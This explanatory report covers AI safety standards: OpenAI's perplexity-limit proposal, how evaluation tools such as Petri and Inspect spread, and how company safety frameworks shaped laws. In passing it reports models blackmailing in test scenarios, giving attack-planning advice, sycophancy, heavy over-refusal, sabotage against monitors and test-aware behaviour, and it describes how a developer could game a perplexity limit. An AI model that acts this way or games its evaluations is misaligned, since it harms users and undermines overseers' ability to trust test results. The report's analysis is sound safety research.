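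| Total per byte | 0.2 nats | 0.2 nats |

The two models predict the text equally well, but if the industry set a limit of 0.70 nats per token, company B would already have crossed it, while company A could keep training. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens removes the discrepancy, because the text has the same number of bytes for both companies. A limit of 0.175 nats per byte would equal 0.70 per token for company A, which averages 4 bytes per token, and about 0.55 for company B, which averages 3.125.

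According to Davidmanheim, several OpenAI employees quickly replied that the company wasn't making a specific proposal and that the adjustment wasn't hard. They are right that the arithmetic is easy, and Pachocki's wording leaves room for the adjustment. Davidmanheim still objects that a company negotiating a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave its competitors to explain why the rule needs changing to be fair.

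The problem may affect comparisons between OpenAI's own models. GPT-3 used about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. OpenAI changed its tokenizer again with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for the change. If the new tokenizer divided the same text into 5% fewer tokens, a model as good as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91, and uncorrected figures would understate OpenAI's progress since GPT-4. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing its results per byte.

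### What the correction leaves unsolved

A per-byte figure is comparable only if both models read the same text. OpenAI tests on its internal codebase because it relies most on those results. Code is repetitive, so 0.2 nats per byte on code could mean much less than 0.2 on a collection of novels. A model trained on a lot of similar code would also have an advantage. Pachocki concedes that developers use different test data and training mixtures, and says that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what they were trained on. He expects companies to find transferable comparisons once they agree to be open.

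InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures. A neutral body could solve much of this problem by keeping a secret collection of text on many subjects and in many languages and running every developer's base model on it. Developers would have to give that body access to models they normally don't release.

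A developer close to a perplexity limit would want its model to score badly on the test. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that it must be easy to raise perplexity while hardly harming the capabilities that matter. In an extreme case, a developer could make its model always put 10% of its probability on a nonsense token. Every correct token would get 90% of its former probability, which adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, to the log-perplexity. A model at 0.68 would score 0.785, which looks worse than OpenAI's recent model. The developer could block the nonsense token when running the model and recover the original exactly. An evaluator with full access would spot this trick at once, but might miss a subtler one. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be easy, but thinks most other plausible measures are easier to game.

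Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He infers that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. A perplexity limit just below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed almost all of it. Pachocki says "perplexity and other measurements", so other tests could cover these gains, but they would bring back the problems with benchmarks that perplexity was supposed to avoid.

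A developer that stops at a perplexity limit can still discover better training methods. Stein-Perlman fears that it would accumulate them, and that a rival could steal them and use them all at once. He would rather cap companies' computing power or, failing that, make them wait before deploying a model. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, considers perplexity a much better basis for a limit than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using the same computing power more efficiently. Both points are sound, since a cap on computing power lets models improve as methods improve, while a perplexity limit holds base models back but lets unused methods accumulate.

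Some text is unpredictable, so a model's log-perplexity can't fall below a certain floor. Nobody knows where that floor is for OpenAI's data, and Pachocki expects smaller gains to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach it. If the floor were 0.60, going from 0.80 to 0.70 and then from 0.70 to 0.65 would each remove half of the remaining avoidable error. If it were 0.50, the same two steps would remove a third and then a quarter. Evenly spaced limits could therefore allow increasingly large jumps in capability, and nobody could predict how much larger they would be.

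Converting to bytes also does not help define the milestone for lifting the limit. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon find a way to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even if it is. If he is right, an agreement to wait for that evidence could last for years, and companies would face growing pressure to accept weaker evidence. The prospect of a long wait would also make them less willing to sign.

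### Support, criticism and adoption

Altman backed the proposal immediately and called the post "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile", according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, described perplexity as a natural metric to track and set limits around. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thanked OpenAI for sharing the figures, which isn't the same as endorsing a limit. Mowshowitz considers perplexity a useful but incomplete measure. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it used little test data.

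No rival had publicly adopted the proposal in its first days. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) notes that neither OpenAI's post nor TechCrunch's article about it mentions any other developer agreeing. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic has said it prefers capability evaluations, and complains that the company hasn't named a specific alternative. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that Amodei's plan for legislation also includes thresholds that models may not cross without matching safety improvements, but that a government agency would set them.

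Altman hopes to pursue the idea through the White House Accord's work on standards. In the meantime, Mowshowitz suggests a smaller step: Anthropic, Google and other developers should publish perplexity figures for their own successive models, even if nobody can compare them across companies yet. Each company could do this with its existing tokenizer and test data but, as Pachocki describes, would give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands.

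## How published methods and tools spread between developers

OpenAI's perplexity limit would require agreement from rivals, but most safety methods spread without one because a developer publishes a method and others decide whether to use it. Companies seldom say whose work they have copied, so the evidence of influence depends on how the method spread.

### Six channels

A paper can pass on a method if it contains enough detail for outsiders to repeat the work. Citations are weak evidence that others have adopted the method, since researchers cite plenty of work they never try. A rival developer reporting its own results with the method is much stronger evidence, especially if those results affect a release. For example, Hugging Face's reproduction of the Jacobian lens shows that outsiders can follow Anthropic's description, but not that a competing developer relies on the lens.

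Open-source tools give other developers working code, which leaves them fewer decisions to make. Download counts are also weak evidence of adoption. It would be more convincing if a developer dropped its own equivalent, or named the tool and its settings in a system card.

Meta has used its rivals' tests to evaluate its own model. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) includes results from two tests that Anthropic released. SHADE-Arena measures whether a model can complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, and Agentic Misalignment is a set of fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or leak documents. Two more tests are labeled "GDM", presumably for Google DeepMind. Meta uses all four to assess the risk of losing control of a model, one of the three catastrophic risks in its release policy.

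A shared test doesn't guarantee comparable numbers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 6.5 on SHADE-Arena in Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* of April 2026 and 1.6 in the July report. Meta may have changed the settings, Google may have updated the model, or the difference may be due to chance.

In joint testing, developers run their tests on each other's models. This channel has worked if one developer later changes a test or a model because of what another found.

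Staff who change employer know things that papers leave out, such as which settings failed. Amodei describes this channel in his story about new recruits and their former employers. Good evidence for it would be a method that appears at the new employer soon after the move and includes unpublished details. If those details are missing, the new employer may have learned the method from the paper.

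Evaluators that work for several developers can spread methods between them, even if the developers' own staff never meet. Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator, has worked with both OpenAI and Meta. It found that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed, which it could know only because it had tested other models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) attacked OpenAI's prototype biosecurity safeguards from May to August 2025. After each round, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the institute attacked them again, and the two met about once a week. The institute also tests Anthropic's models, so it could reuse what it learned there if its agreements with the companies allow that. If two developers made the same unusual fix after the same evaluator had tested both, that would suggest the evaluator had passed the method between them.

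Customers can spread a method without understanding it. If several large banks put the same test in their purchasing questionnaires, developers that want their business will run it. To show this had happened, a researcher would need a contract that named the test and later results from developers that had never reported it before. These contracts are usually private, so this is probably the hardest channel to study.

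### From model cards to system cards

Google researchers proposed the model card in 2018–19 as a short document to accompany a machine learning model and explain what the model was for, how its makers had tested it and how well it worked for different groups of people. Results for each group let a buyer see differences that can't be seen from the average alone. For example, a face recognition system that is right 98% of the time on average could be right 99% of the time for a group that makes up nine tenths of the test data and only 89% of the time for everyone else.

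Frontier developers now publish much longer documents under various names. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), for example, is called a "model card" in its introduction. The emphasis has also shifted from unequal accuracy towards misuse and dangerous capabilities. xAI reports on malicious use, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) covers disallowed content, jailbreaks, prompt injection, health questions and simulated conversations about mental health.

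Model cards came first by several years, and their influence is easy to trace by name. They also changed practice, since developers that had no part in the original proposal now publish something similar. It is harder to say whether this would have happened without the proposal. Manufacturers had supplied data sheets with their products for decades, and somebody would probably have applied the idea to AI. The Google researchers' proposal most likely affected when this happened and what people called it.

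Although developers share a reporting format, the amount of evidence they report varies widely. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared what seven developers reported about one model each. For biological and chemical risks, Anthropic reported more than ten evaluations of Claude Opus 4, with human and AI results for comparison. Google DeepMind gave a moderate amount of detail on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and DeepSeek reported nothing on R1. Samadi, in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, finds that the best system cards let a reader follow the reasoning from a test result to a risk level and then to the decision to release. In weaker cards, the safety language is so fluent that readers may feel reassured without seeing much evidence.

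Model cards have had a large influence on the vocabulary and format developers use, some influence on their methods, and none on the scores a model must reach to pass. California can require a report with every new frontier model partly because developers already knew how to write one.

### The OpenAI–Anthropic exercise

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They used the same API as paying developers, but each company switched off some external filters that would have blocked the other's tests.

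*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. An auditing agent, a version of Claude Opus 4 that would not refuse harmful requests, carried out most of the testing. It invented scenarios from 250 short instructions and played the other people in them. A second copy of Claude scored the resulting conversations, about 1,000 of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns.

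None of the models was "egregiously misaligned", but all of them did something worrying. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped most readily with misuse, including by giving advice on planning terrorist attacks, and a direct request was usually enough. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. In the worst cases, models encouraged simulated users who seemed to be having delusions. Overall, o3 did as well as Anthropic's own models or better, though it blackmailed someone in 9% of trials in a separate set of scenarios.

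OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were very good at keeping hidden instructions secret but easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. In tests for made-up facts, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while the OpenAI models refused less often but made up more facts.

It isn't obvious which of these is better. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, one model refuses 70, answers 10 correctly and gets 20 wrong, while another refuses 10, answers 45 correctly and gets 45 wrong. The first gives fewer wrong answers, but two thirds of its answers are wrong, compared with half of the second model's. People writing a standard for factual accuracy would have to decide whether to measure wrong answers as a share of all questions or only of those answered.

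Some of the differences came from the testing software, which Anthropic had built for Claude. It required OpenAI's models to request tools in an unfamiliar text format, which almost certainly caused the clear errors that GPT-4o and o3 made in about 6% of transcripts. Anthropic also couldn't see the other models' private reasoning or preserve it between turns. The Claude models were far better at sabotage on SHADE-Arena, but Bowman and colleagues attribute most of that gap to how well each model handled the tooling. Both companies warned readers against exact comparisons.

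The exercise is a weak example of influence between developers. Anthropic says it improved its testing tools as a result. OpenAI says Anthropic's findings mostly matched its existing priorities, and it launched GPT-5, with less sycophancy and better resistance to misuse, before either report came out. OpenAI would probably have made those improvements anyway. No standard came directly from the exercise. But it showed that two competitors could test each other's models and publish unflattering results without a regulator requiring it.

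OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run and wanted more standardised software for the next round. But Bowman and colleagues expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because they take a lot of organising and require expertise with unfamiliar models. (Cooperation between competitors can also raise antitrust questions.) They thought releasing the tests openly would reach more people.

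### Petri

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for auditing models, about six weeks later. A researcher writes a "seed", a paragraph describing a situation to test. In one seed, the user believes their doctor is poisoning them through a drip. An auditor model then writes the background instructions, plays the user and invents the results of any tools the target model tries to use. If the target refuses, the auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model scores the finished transcript for behaviours such as deception and sycophancy.

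Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports tests of 14 models with 111 seeds, which could approximately recreate the results of the exercise with OpenAI. To reduce bias, five models from three companies took turns as auditor and judge, so each target went through 555 conversations and received 2,775 scores. Anthropic found slight evidence that some judges favoured models from their own company, which gives rivals good reason to distrust any test with a single judge.

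It is hard to set a pass mark for Petri's average scores because they depend on which seeds are used. Suppose 10 seeds out of 100 give a model a reason to deceive someone, and the model scores 0.5 on those and zero on the rest, for an average deception score of 0.05. If the next version has 30 such seeds out of 100, the same model averages 0.15. Comparisons between models on the same seeds are more useful. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) tested whether Petri could distinguish ordinary models from copies with their safety training removed, and found almost perfect separation on Petri's general score for "concerning" behaviour. The experiment was designed to show only that at least one of Petri's 38 scores works, and it used models small enough to run locally.

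The tool also changes from version to version. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds and a filter that makes the auditor rewrite anything implausible. The filter and edits to the old seeds together cut evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%. Several models took less unprompted initiative in the new version, apparently because they overlooked temptations that had become harder to spot. A developer that compared its old and new scores might wrongly conclude that its model had become more cautious.

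In May 2026 Anthropic gave Petri, its AI test tool, to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation software (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic wanted people to see the tool's results as neutral, much as the IETF's name made Netscape's protocol easier for Microsoft to accept. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current version as a collaboration with UK AISI's Red Team, based on Anthropic's original work.

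Anthropic had used Petri to assess every Claude model from Sonnet 4.5 up to the handover. UK AISI made it a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) calls Petri a leading tool and mentions several other users, including independent evaluators who tested the safety of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. None of these outside users is a frontier developer that competes with Anthropic. Rivals' models are still audited with Petri, because anyone who can send prompts to a model can audit it without its developer's help.

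Petri preceded these uses and its users name it, so the connection is not in doubt. It has changed evaluators' work more than that of rival developers. UK AISI could probably have built an auditing agent without Anthropic, but might have tested for different behaviours. Petri's default seeds and scores reflect what worried Anthropic's researchers in 2025, although they describe the defaults as examples and encourage users to change them. That flexibility is useful for research but makes it harder to write Petri into a standard. *Audit tools of the trade* found that the background material an auditor model receives can affect what it gets the target to do. A rule requiring Petri would have to specify the version, seeds, auditor, judge and background material.

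### Inspect

Petri runs on Inspect, software that UK AISI, a government body, released in May 2024 for testing language models. A researcher supplies the questions or tasks and a scoring method, and Inspect connects to the model, runs the test and keeps a detailed log. Researchers can then run the same test on models from different developers.

Apollo Research had used its own software for tens of thousands of test runs before it switched to Inspect after a three-month trial. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains that moving its tests into its partners' software had been "quite painful", and that Inspect would provide features Apollo would have needed months to build. Apollo accepted weeks of conversion work, slower changes to the software and less control over its design. It hoped that other evaluators would make Inspect the default format for sharing tests.

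Many organizations have adopted Inspect. METR built its evaluation platform on it and considers it central to its work, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. Other governments also use Inspect, more than 240 people have contributed code, and a companion collection contains over 200 ready-made tests. Staff moves also played a part. JJ Allaire, who created Inspect at UK AISI, founded Meridian Labs, which now maintains Petri.

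Inspect does well on all four tests of influence. It came before the tools built on it, which depend on its code, and Apollo gave up a working alternative to use it. Without Inspect, evaluators would probably have kept translating tests between formats for longer. It is also a compatibility standard, like TLS.

Inspect, the UK government's software for testing AI models, has no pass mark, and a developer can use it for a demanding test, a trivial one or a test it never publishes. That flexibility helps to explain why Inspect spread more easily than a safety requirement would. The OECD's *Inspect* entry in an international catalogue of AI tools doesn't oblige anyone to use the software. The UK government has influenced how evaluators run their tests without deciding which tests a developer must run or what result is good enough.

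### What publication leaves out

Tests have spread further than methods for training models to behave well. In a study with Thinking Machines Lab, members of Anthropic's fellowship programme gave models more than 300,000 scenarios in which two principles conflicted. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them. Anthropic and OpenAI also use different methods to train models to follow their principles.

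Bowman and colleagues write that developers do a significant share of alignment testing internally and publish it late or not at all, which makes it easier for each developer to miss problems. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi (2026) compares eight release documents from four developers and warns that the evidence most important to a decision can stay inside the company.

Developers have some good reasons for withholding details. Meta doesn't describe all its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse because the details would help people get round them. Anthropic removed the recipes from its transcripts of GPT-4.1 explaining how to weaponise anthrax. Competition is another likely motive, since a detailed account of a training method would help rivals build better models.

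Publishing a test can also make it less reliable, because a later model may have seen it during training or at least recognise the type of scenario. When Meta followed up Apollo's finding about evaluation awareness, it found signs that awareness had changed Muse Spark's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, mainly external ones with publicly available material. On Anthropic's published Agentic Misalignment test, where lower is better, Muse Spark scored 47.7 and version 1.1 scored 1.1. Meta may have made the model much safer, but the score alone can't rule out that the newer model recognised the test.

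Selective reporting is harder to defend. Suppose two models are equally safe, so each has an even chance of winning any comparison. If one developer chooses five tests in advance, its model has a 3% chance of winning all five. If the developer instead runs ten tests and publishes its best five, the chance of showing five wins rises to 62%. Readers can't detect this unless the developer also lists the tests it left out. Leaving out a result can be reasonable, though. Bowman and colleagues gave no scores for strategic deception because their judge model often failed to track what had happened, and they explained this in the report.

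Outsiders can't reproduce some results, even when the developer describes them honestly. Anthropic's half of the joint exercise used a version of Claude that lacked the usual refusals and isn't available to ordinary customers. OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make its open-weight gpt-oss models with further training. It asked outside assessors to review the method but not to repeat the experiments, because few organisations have the computing power and expertise. OpenAI changed the training process after their comments, and recorded which suggestions it adopted and why it rejected the others. Such a review can identify a badly designed experiment but would probably miss an error in the code.

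Developers could publish a testing method while somebody else keeps the test questions secret. Petri would suit this arrangement because its questions, called seeds, are separate from its software. An evaluator such as UK AISI could write new seeds for each round, run them on every developer's models and release them once they were no longer in use. Other researchers could then check the old rounds, and developers couldn't train their models on the next round's seeds in advance.

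## Safety frameworks: from one company's policy to law

A frontier safety framework is a document, so rivals can copy it more easily than software or a test, and legislators can use it without mastering the research behind it. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it developed with METR, in September 2023. By the end of 2025, the European Union, California and New York had written frameworks into their rules. This is the clearest case so far of one developer's safety work becoming a standard for others. But legislators mostly adopted the format, and each company still largely decides how much risk is acceptable.

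### How a framework works

Anthropic used if-then commitments to prepare for dangers that no existing model posed (Anthropic, 2026). If a model's capabilities passed a threshold, the company would have to introduce a stricter set of safeguards. It called each set an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely open, because it was hard to say what safeguards a model several generations away would need.

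The main worry behind the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, for example, is that a model could help people with fairly modest resources and expertise to make one. A model that might do so must have ASL-3 safeguards, which come in two parts. The first part limits what users can get out of the model. Anthropic's October 2024 plan for this had four layers. The company would vet organisations that needed looser restrictions, run classifiers on prompts and answers in real time, examine conversations more thoroughly afterwards, and respond quickly to new jailbreaks. The second part protects the model's weights from thieves, who could otherwise run the model without those layers. Staff would need a colleague's approval to access the weights, and their access would be temporary.

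Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. It says the costs were reasonable and that it developed more accurate classifiers because its own policy required them.

This example leaves out how much risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting with that question, as companies do in older high-risk industries. A developer would first state its risk tolerance, meaning how severe a harm it will accept and with what probability. It would then choose one indicator of the danger and another of how well the safeguards work, and use a risk model to connect them.

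Suppose 1,000 people a year seriously try to get an AI model's help with a biological weapon, and each one who gets past the safeguards has a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying out an attack. Without safeguards, the developer should expect one attack every ten years. If it will tolerate only one attack in 1,000 years, the safeguards have to stop 99% of the attempts. If the next model doubles the chance of an attack to 1 in 5,000, the safeguards have to stop 99.5%. Real figures would be very uncertain, but a developer that wrote them down would at least show outsiders what it was assuming.

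Anthropic has found even its simpler thresholds hard to apply. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. The company applied the safeguards anyway as a precaution. That is sensible for one company, but it gave Anthropic a weak argument for asking everyone else to do the same.

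A company that writes its own framework also judges its own compliance. After the first year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason before it answers. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed testing. The change may well have been an improvement, and Anthropic disclosed the lapses voluntarily, but a regulated company normally can't extend its own deadlines after missing one.

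### How the format spread

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic says that its own policy encouraged both. The dates and the similar structure support this, although the idea didn't come from Anthropic alone, since METR had a part in the original policy. Anthropic also says that some other companies have added classifiers for biological weapons much like its ASL-3 classifiers, which would mean that a safety method spread as well as the policy format.

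Later in May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. No government could fine a company for breaking these promises.

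The deadline seems to have mattered a lot. Bengio and colleagues report that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12. If it was exactly 12, at most four companies besides Anthropic had one when the year began, 15 months after Anthropic published its policy, and some of those had already signed the commitments in Seoul. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund write that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Companies probably took much of the design from Anthropic, though much of the pressure to adopt a framework came from governments.

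### What the twelve frameworks promise

A company can publish a framework that promises very little. In a study at the non-profit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria to assess what each company had committed to. They gave a quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each score. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

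The researchers also calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |

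Governance has the largest gap, perhaps because companies can borrow good practices from other industries. Risk analysis has the smallest, and even the combined best practices score only 39%, which suggests that developers still lack some of the methods they need. A law could therefore raise governance standards fairly quickly by requiring what one company already does, but better risk analysis may need more research first.

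All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance. Many thresholds depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most companies also wrote that they "may consider" important steps, such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate", so an outsider can hardly show that a company has broken its promise. Seven scored zero for internal audit, and most scored close to zero on looking for risks nobody has identified yet.

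The scores depend on a demanding benchmark that draws on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Its lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the study, so someone with a different idea of a good framework might have graded the companies differently. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that a company's practice may be better or worse than its documents suggest. They also checked only whether a commitment was present, without judging its quality. These limitations don't account for the vague wording, which anyone can check in the documents.

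Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better as internal tools for a company than as a way for outsiders to hold it to account. By then, legislators were using the frameworks to hold companies to account.

### What the laws took from the companies

A law can require a developer to publish a safety framework, and it can also regulate what the framework contains. The requirement to publish is much easier to meet. The EU's July 2025 code of practice has more requirements for content than California's SB 53, which the governor signed two months later.

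| | Anthropic's policy before 2026 | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger thresholds | Capability levels that Anthropic chose | Measurable risk tiers that the developer chooses, including at least one it hasn't reached | An account of how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds |
| Safeguards | A stricter set for each level | A description of the safeguards for each tier | An account of how the developer applies safeguards |
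| If the risk is too high | Pause, with exceptions | Don't proceed until the risk is acceptable by the developer's own criteria | No general duty to stop |
| Who gets the framework | The public | The EU's AI Office, with a public summary where necessary | The public |

The EU code has the same if-then structure. A signatory has to decide in advance which capabilities would be dangerous, describe the safeguards those capabilities would require, and hold back a model if it can't make the risk acceptable. The signatory still chooses the tiers and the criteria for acceptable risk, but the AI Office can object that they are inadequate, a power no one had over voluntary frameworks.

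SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. California doesn't set the thresholds or specify the safeguards, so a developer can choose unambitious thresholds and still fully comply. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the same pattern but requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

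As Stelling and colleagues explain, California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it isn't clear what would count as a violation. One fine would be less than the $20 million a developer might save by skipping a test. Bad publicity would probably deter developers more. The fines also give developers a reason to promise less, because they can be fined only for breaking commitments they have made.

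Anthropic now has both a voluntary framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, written to meet its legal duties. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, says the second is weaker and has no binding provisions on internal deployment, a criticism Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. If Calvin is right, the law has a gap that lets a developer describe how it manages the risks of internal use without promising to do anything in particular. Mowshowitz concludes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic will submit one framework for the law and write another "for real" if it has to.

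Keeping two documents lets Anthropic make ambitious promises in its voluntary policy without risking a fine each time it falls short. But it also means the legal standard may contain less than the policy that inspired it.

Australia's plan of November 2026 includes three duties besides the published framework, outside evaluation and incident reports. Piper Alderman lists them as maintaining security controls throughout development and deployment, managing serious risks, and responding to updated standards as the technology changes. The last duty could prevent a company from relying on an old framework for years, but that will depend largely on who updates the standards. The government hasn't yet said what counts as a serious risk or whether directors could face penalties.

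The plan is weaker evidence of company influence than the EU code is. Each of the six duties reflects a recommendation that a parliamentary committee sent to the prime minister in October. The government announced the plan the same day it released recommendations from a review of how OpenAI agents had got into a government health website. Company frameworks gave Australia an example of what to require, but that accident seems to be much of the reason it acted.

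#### How much the companies influenced the laws

The frameworks came before the laws and are fairly clearly connected to them. Williams and Freund describe company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. Anthropic also lobbied for company practice to become law. In June 2025 Amodei asked for a federal law requiring developers to publish how they test for and reduce serious risks, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. He said that Anthropic already did this and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar policies. He wanted a law because companies might become less willing to disclose this information as their models became more powerful.

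The laws' effect on practice is harder to judge, since most large developers had frameworks before any of the laws took effect. The laws mainly make it harder to abandon a framework. A developer that had never published one, or wanted to withdraw an existing one, would now have to comply or face a penalty.

Without the companies' work, legislators would probably still have regulated severe risks, but they might have borrowed more from industries such as nuclear power. They might then have asked for an explicit risk tolerance and independent checks on the company's decisions, which are among the weakest parts of the frameworks. Nobody can know whether such a law would have passed. The companies' example may have made regulation easier to accept partly because it let each developer choose its own pass mark. Legislators have let AI developers choose both the method and most of the pass mark,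 whereas the Basle Committee let banks use their own models but kept control of the multiplier.

### What Anthropic dropped in version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a substantially different version 3.0. In earlier versions, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 omits this language, which implied that Anthropic would pause if necessary.

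The company also used to specify safeguards two levels beyond its current models' capabilities, but now specifies them only for the next level. It moved a security standard that would protect model weights from theft by the most capable governments into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It still intends to promote these recommendations, but doesn't promise to follow them if other companies don't.

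Version 3.0 also changed the policy on models that can do AI research. Under the old policy, if a model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the most immediate risks from a misaligned model. The new policy has a single, higher threshold, which is a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower threshold, but added that crossing it was becoming hard to rule out and that the decision required more subjective judgement than it would like. A sceptic could fairly say that Anthropic removed a threshold just as it was about to reach it. However, the company had already promised reports on the risk of sabotage by its new frontier models, and it published one for Opus 4.6.

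Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards and added two kinds of public document. Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months, assess the overall risk from its models, including some that only staff can use. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company set for itself and describes as public but not binding. Anthropic has met some of them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October it completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks, about three months early. The system was meant to match everything that outside participants in Anthropic's reward programme could find, and Anthropic itself judged whether it did.

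#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gives three main reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous, so they did not persuade other companies and governments to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And a single company might be unable to introduce some of the safeguards for more capable models. On this last point, Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which says that its highest security level is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

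Anthropic also argues that if it slowed down alone, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund write that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to decide that its models hadn't crossed a threshold, since crossing one could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

These are good arguments against relying on one company's promises. They are less convincing as an explanation of why Anthropic had to drop its promises in 2026, since it had competitors in 2023 too, and the old policy allowed for them. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards if a competitor reached, or was about to reach, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.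 The promise to pause was therefore already weaker than many people believed, and Anthropic did little to correct them.

Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but came to view it more favourably. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they think honest limits are better than promises a company won't keep. They still worry that without the promise to pause, Anthropic is more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a believable warning, because it would have required a sacrifice from Anthropic. If Anthropic instead said in a Risk Report that the risk was too high and then justified a release, the warning would attract much less attention.

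### When the originator weakens a standard

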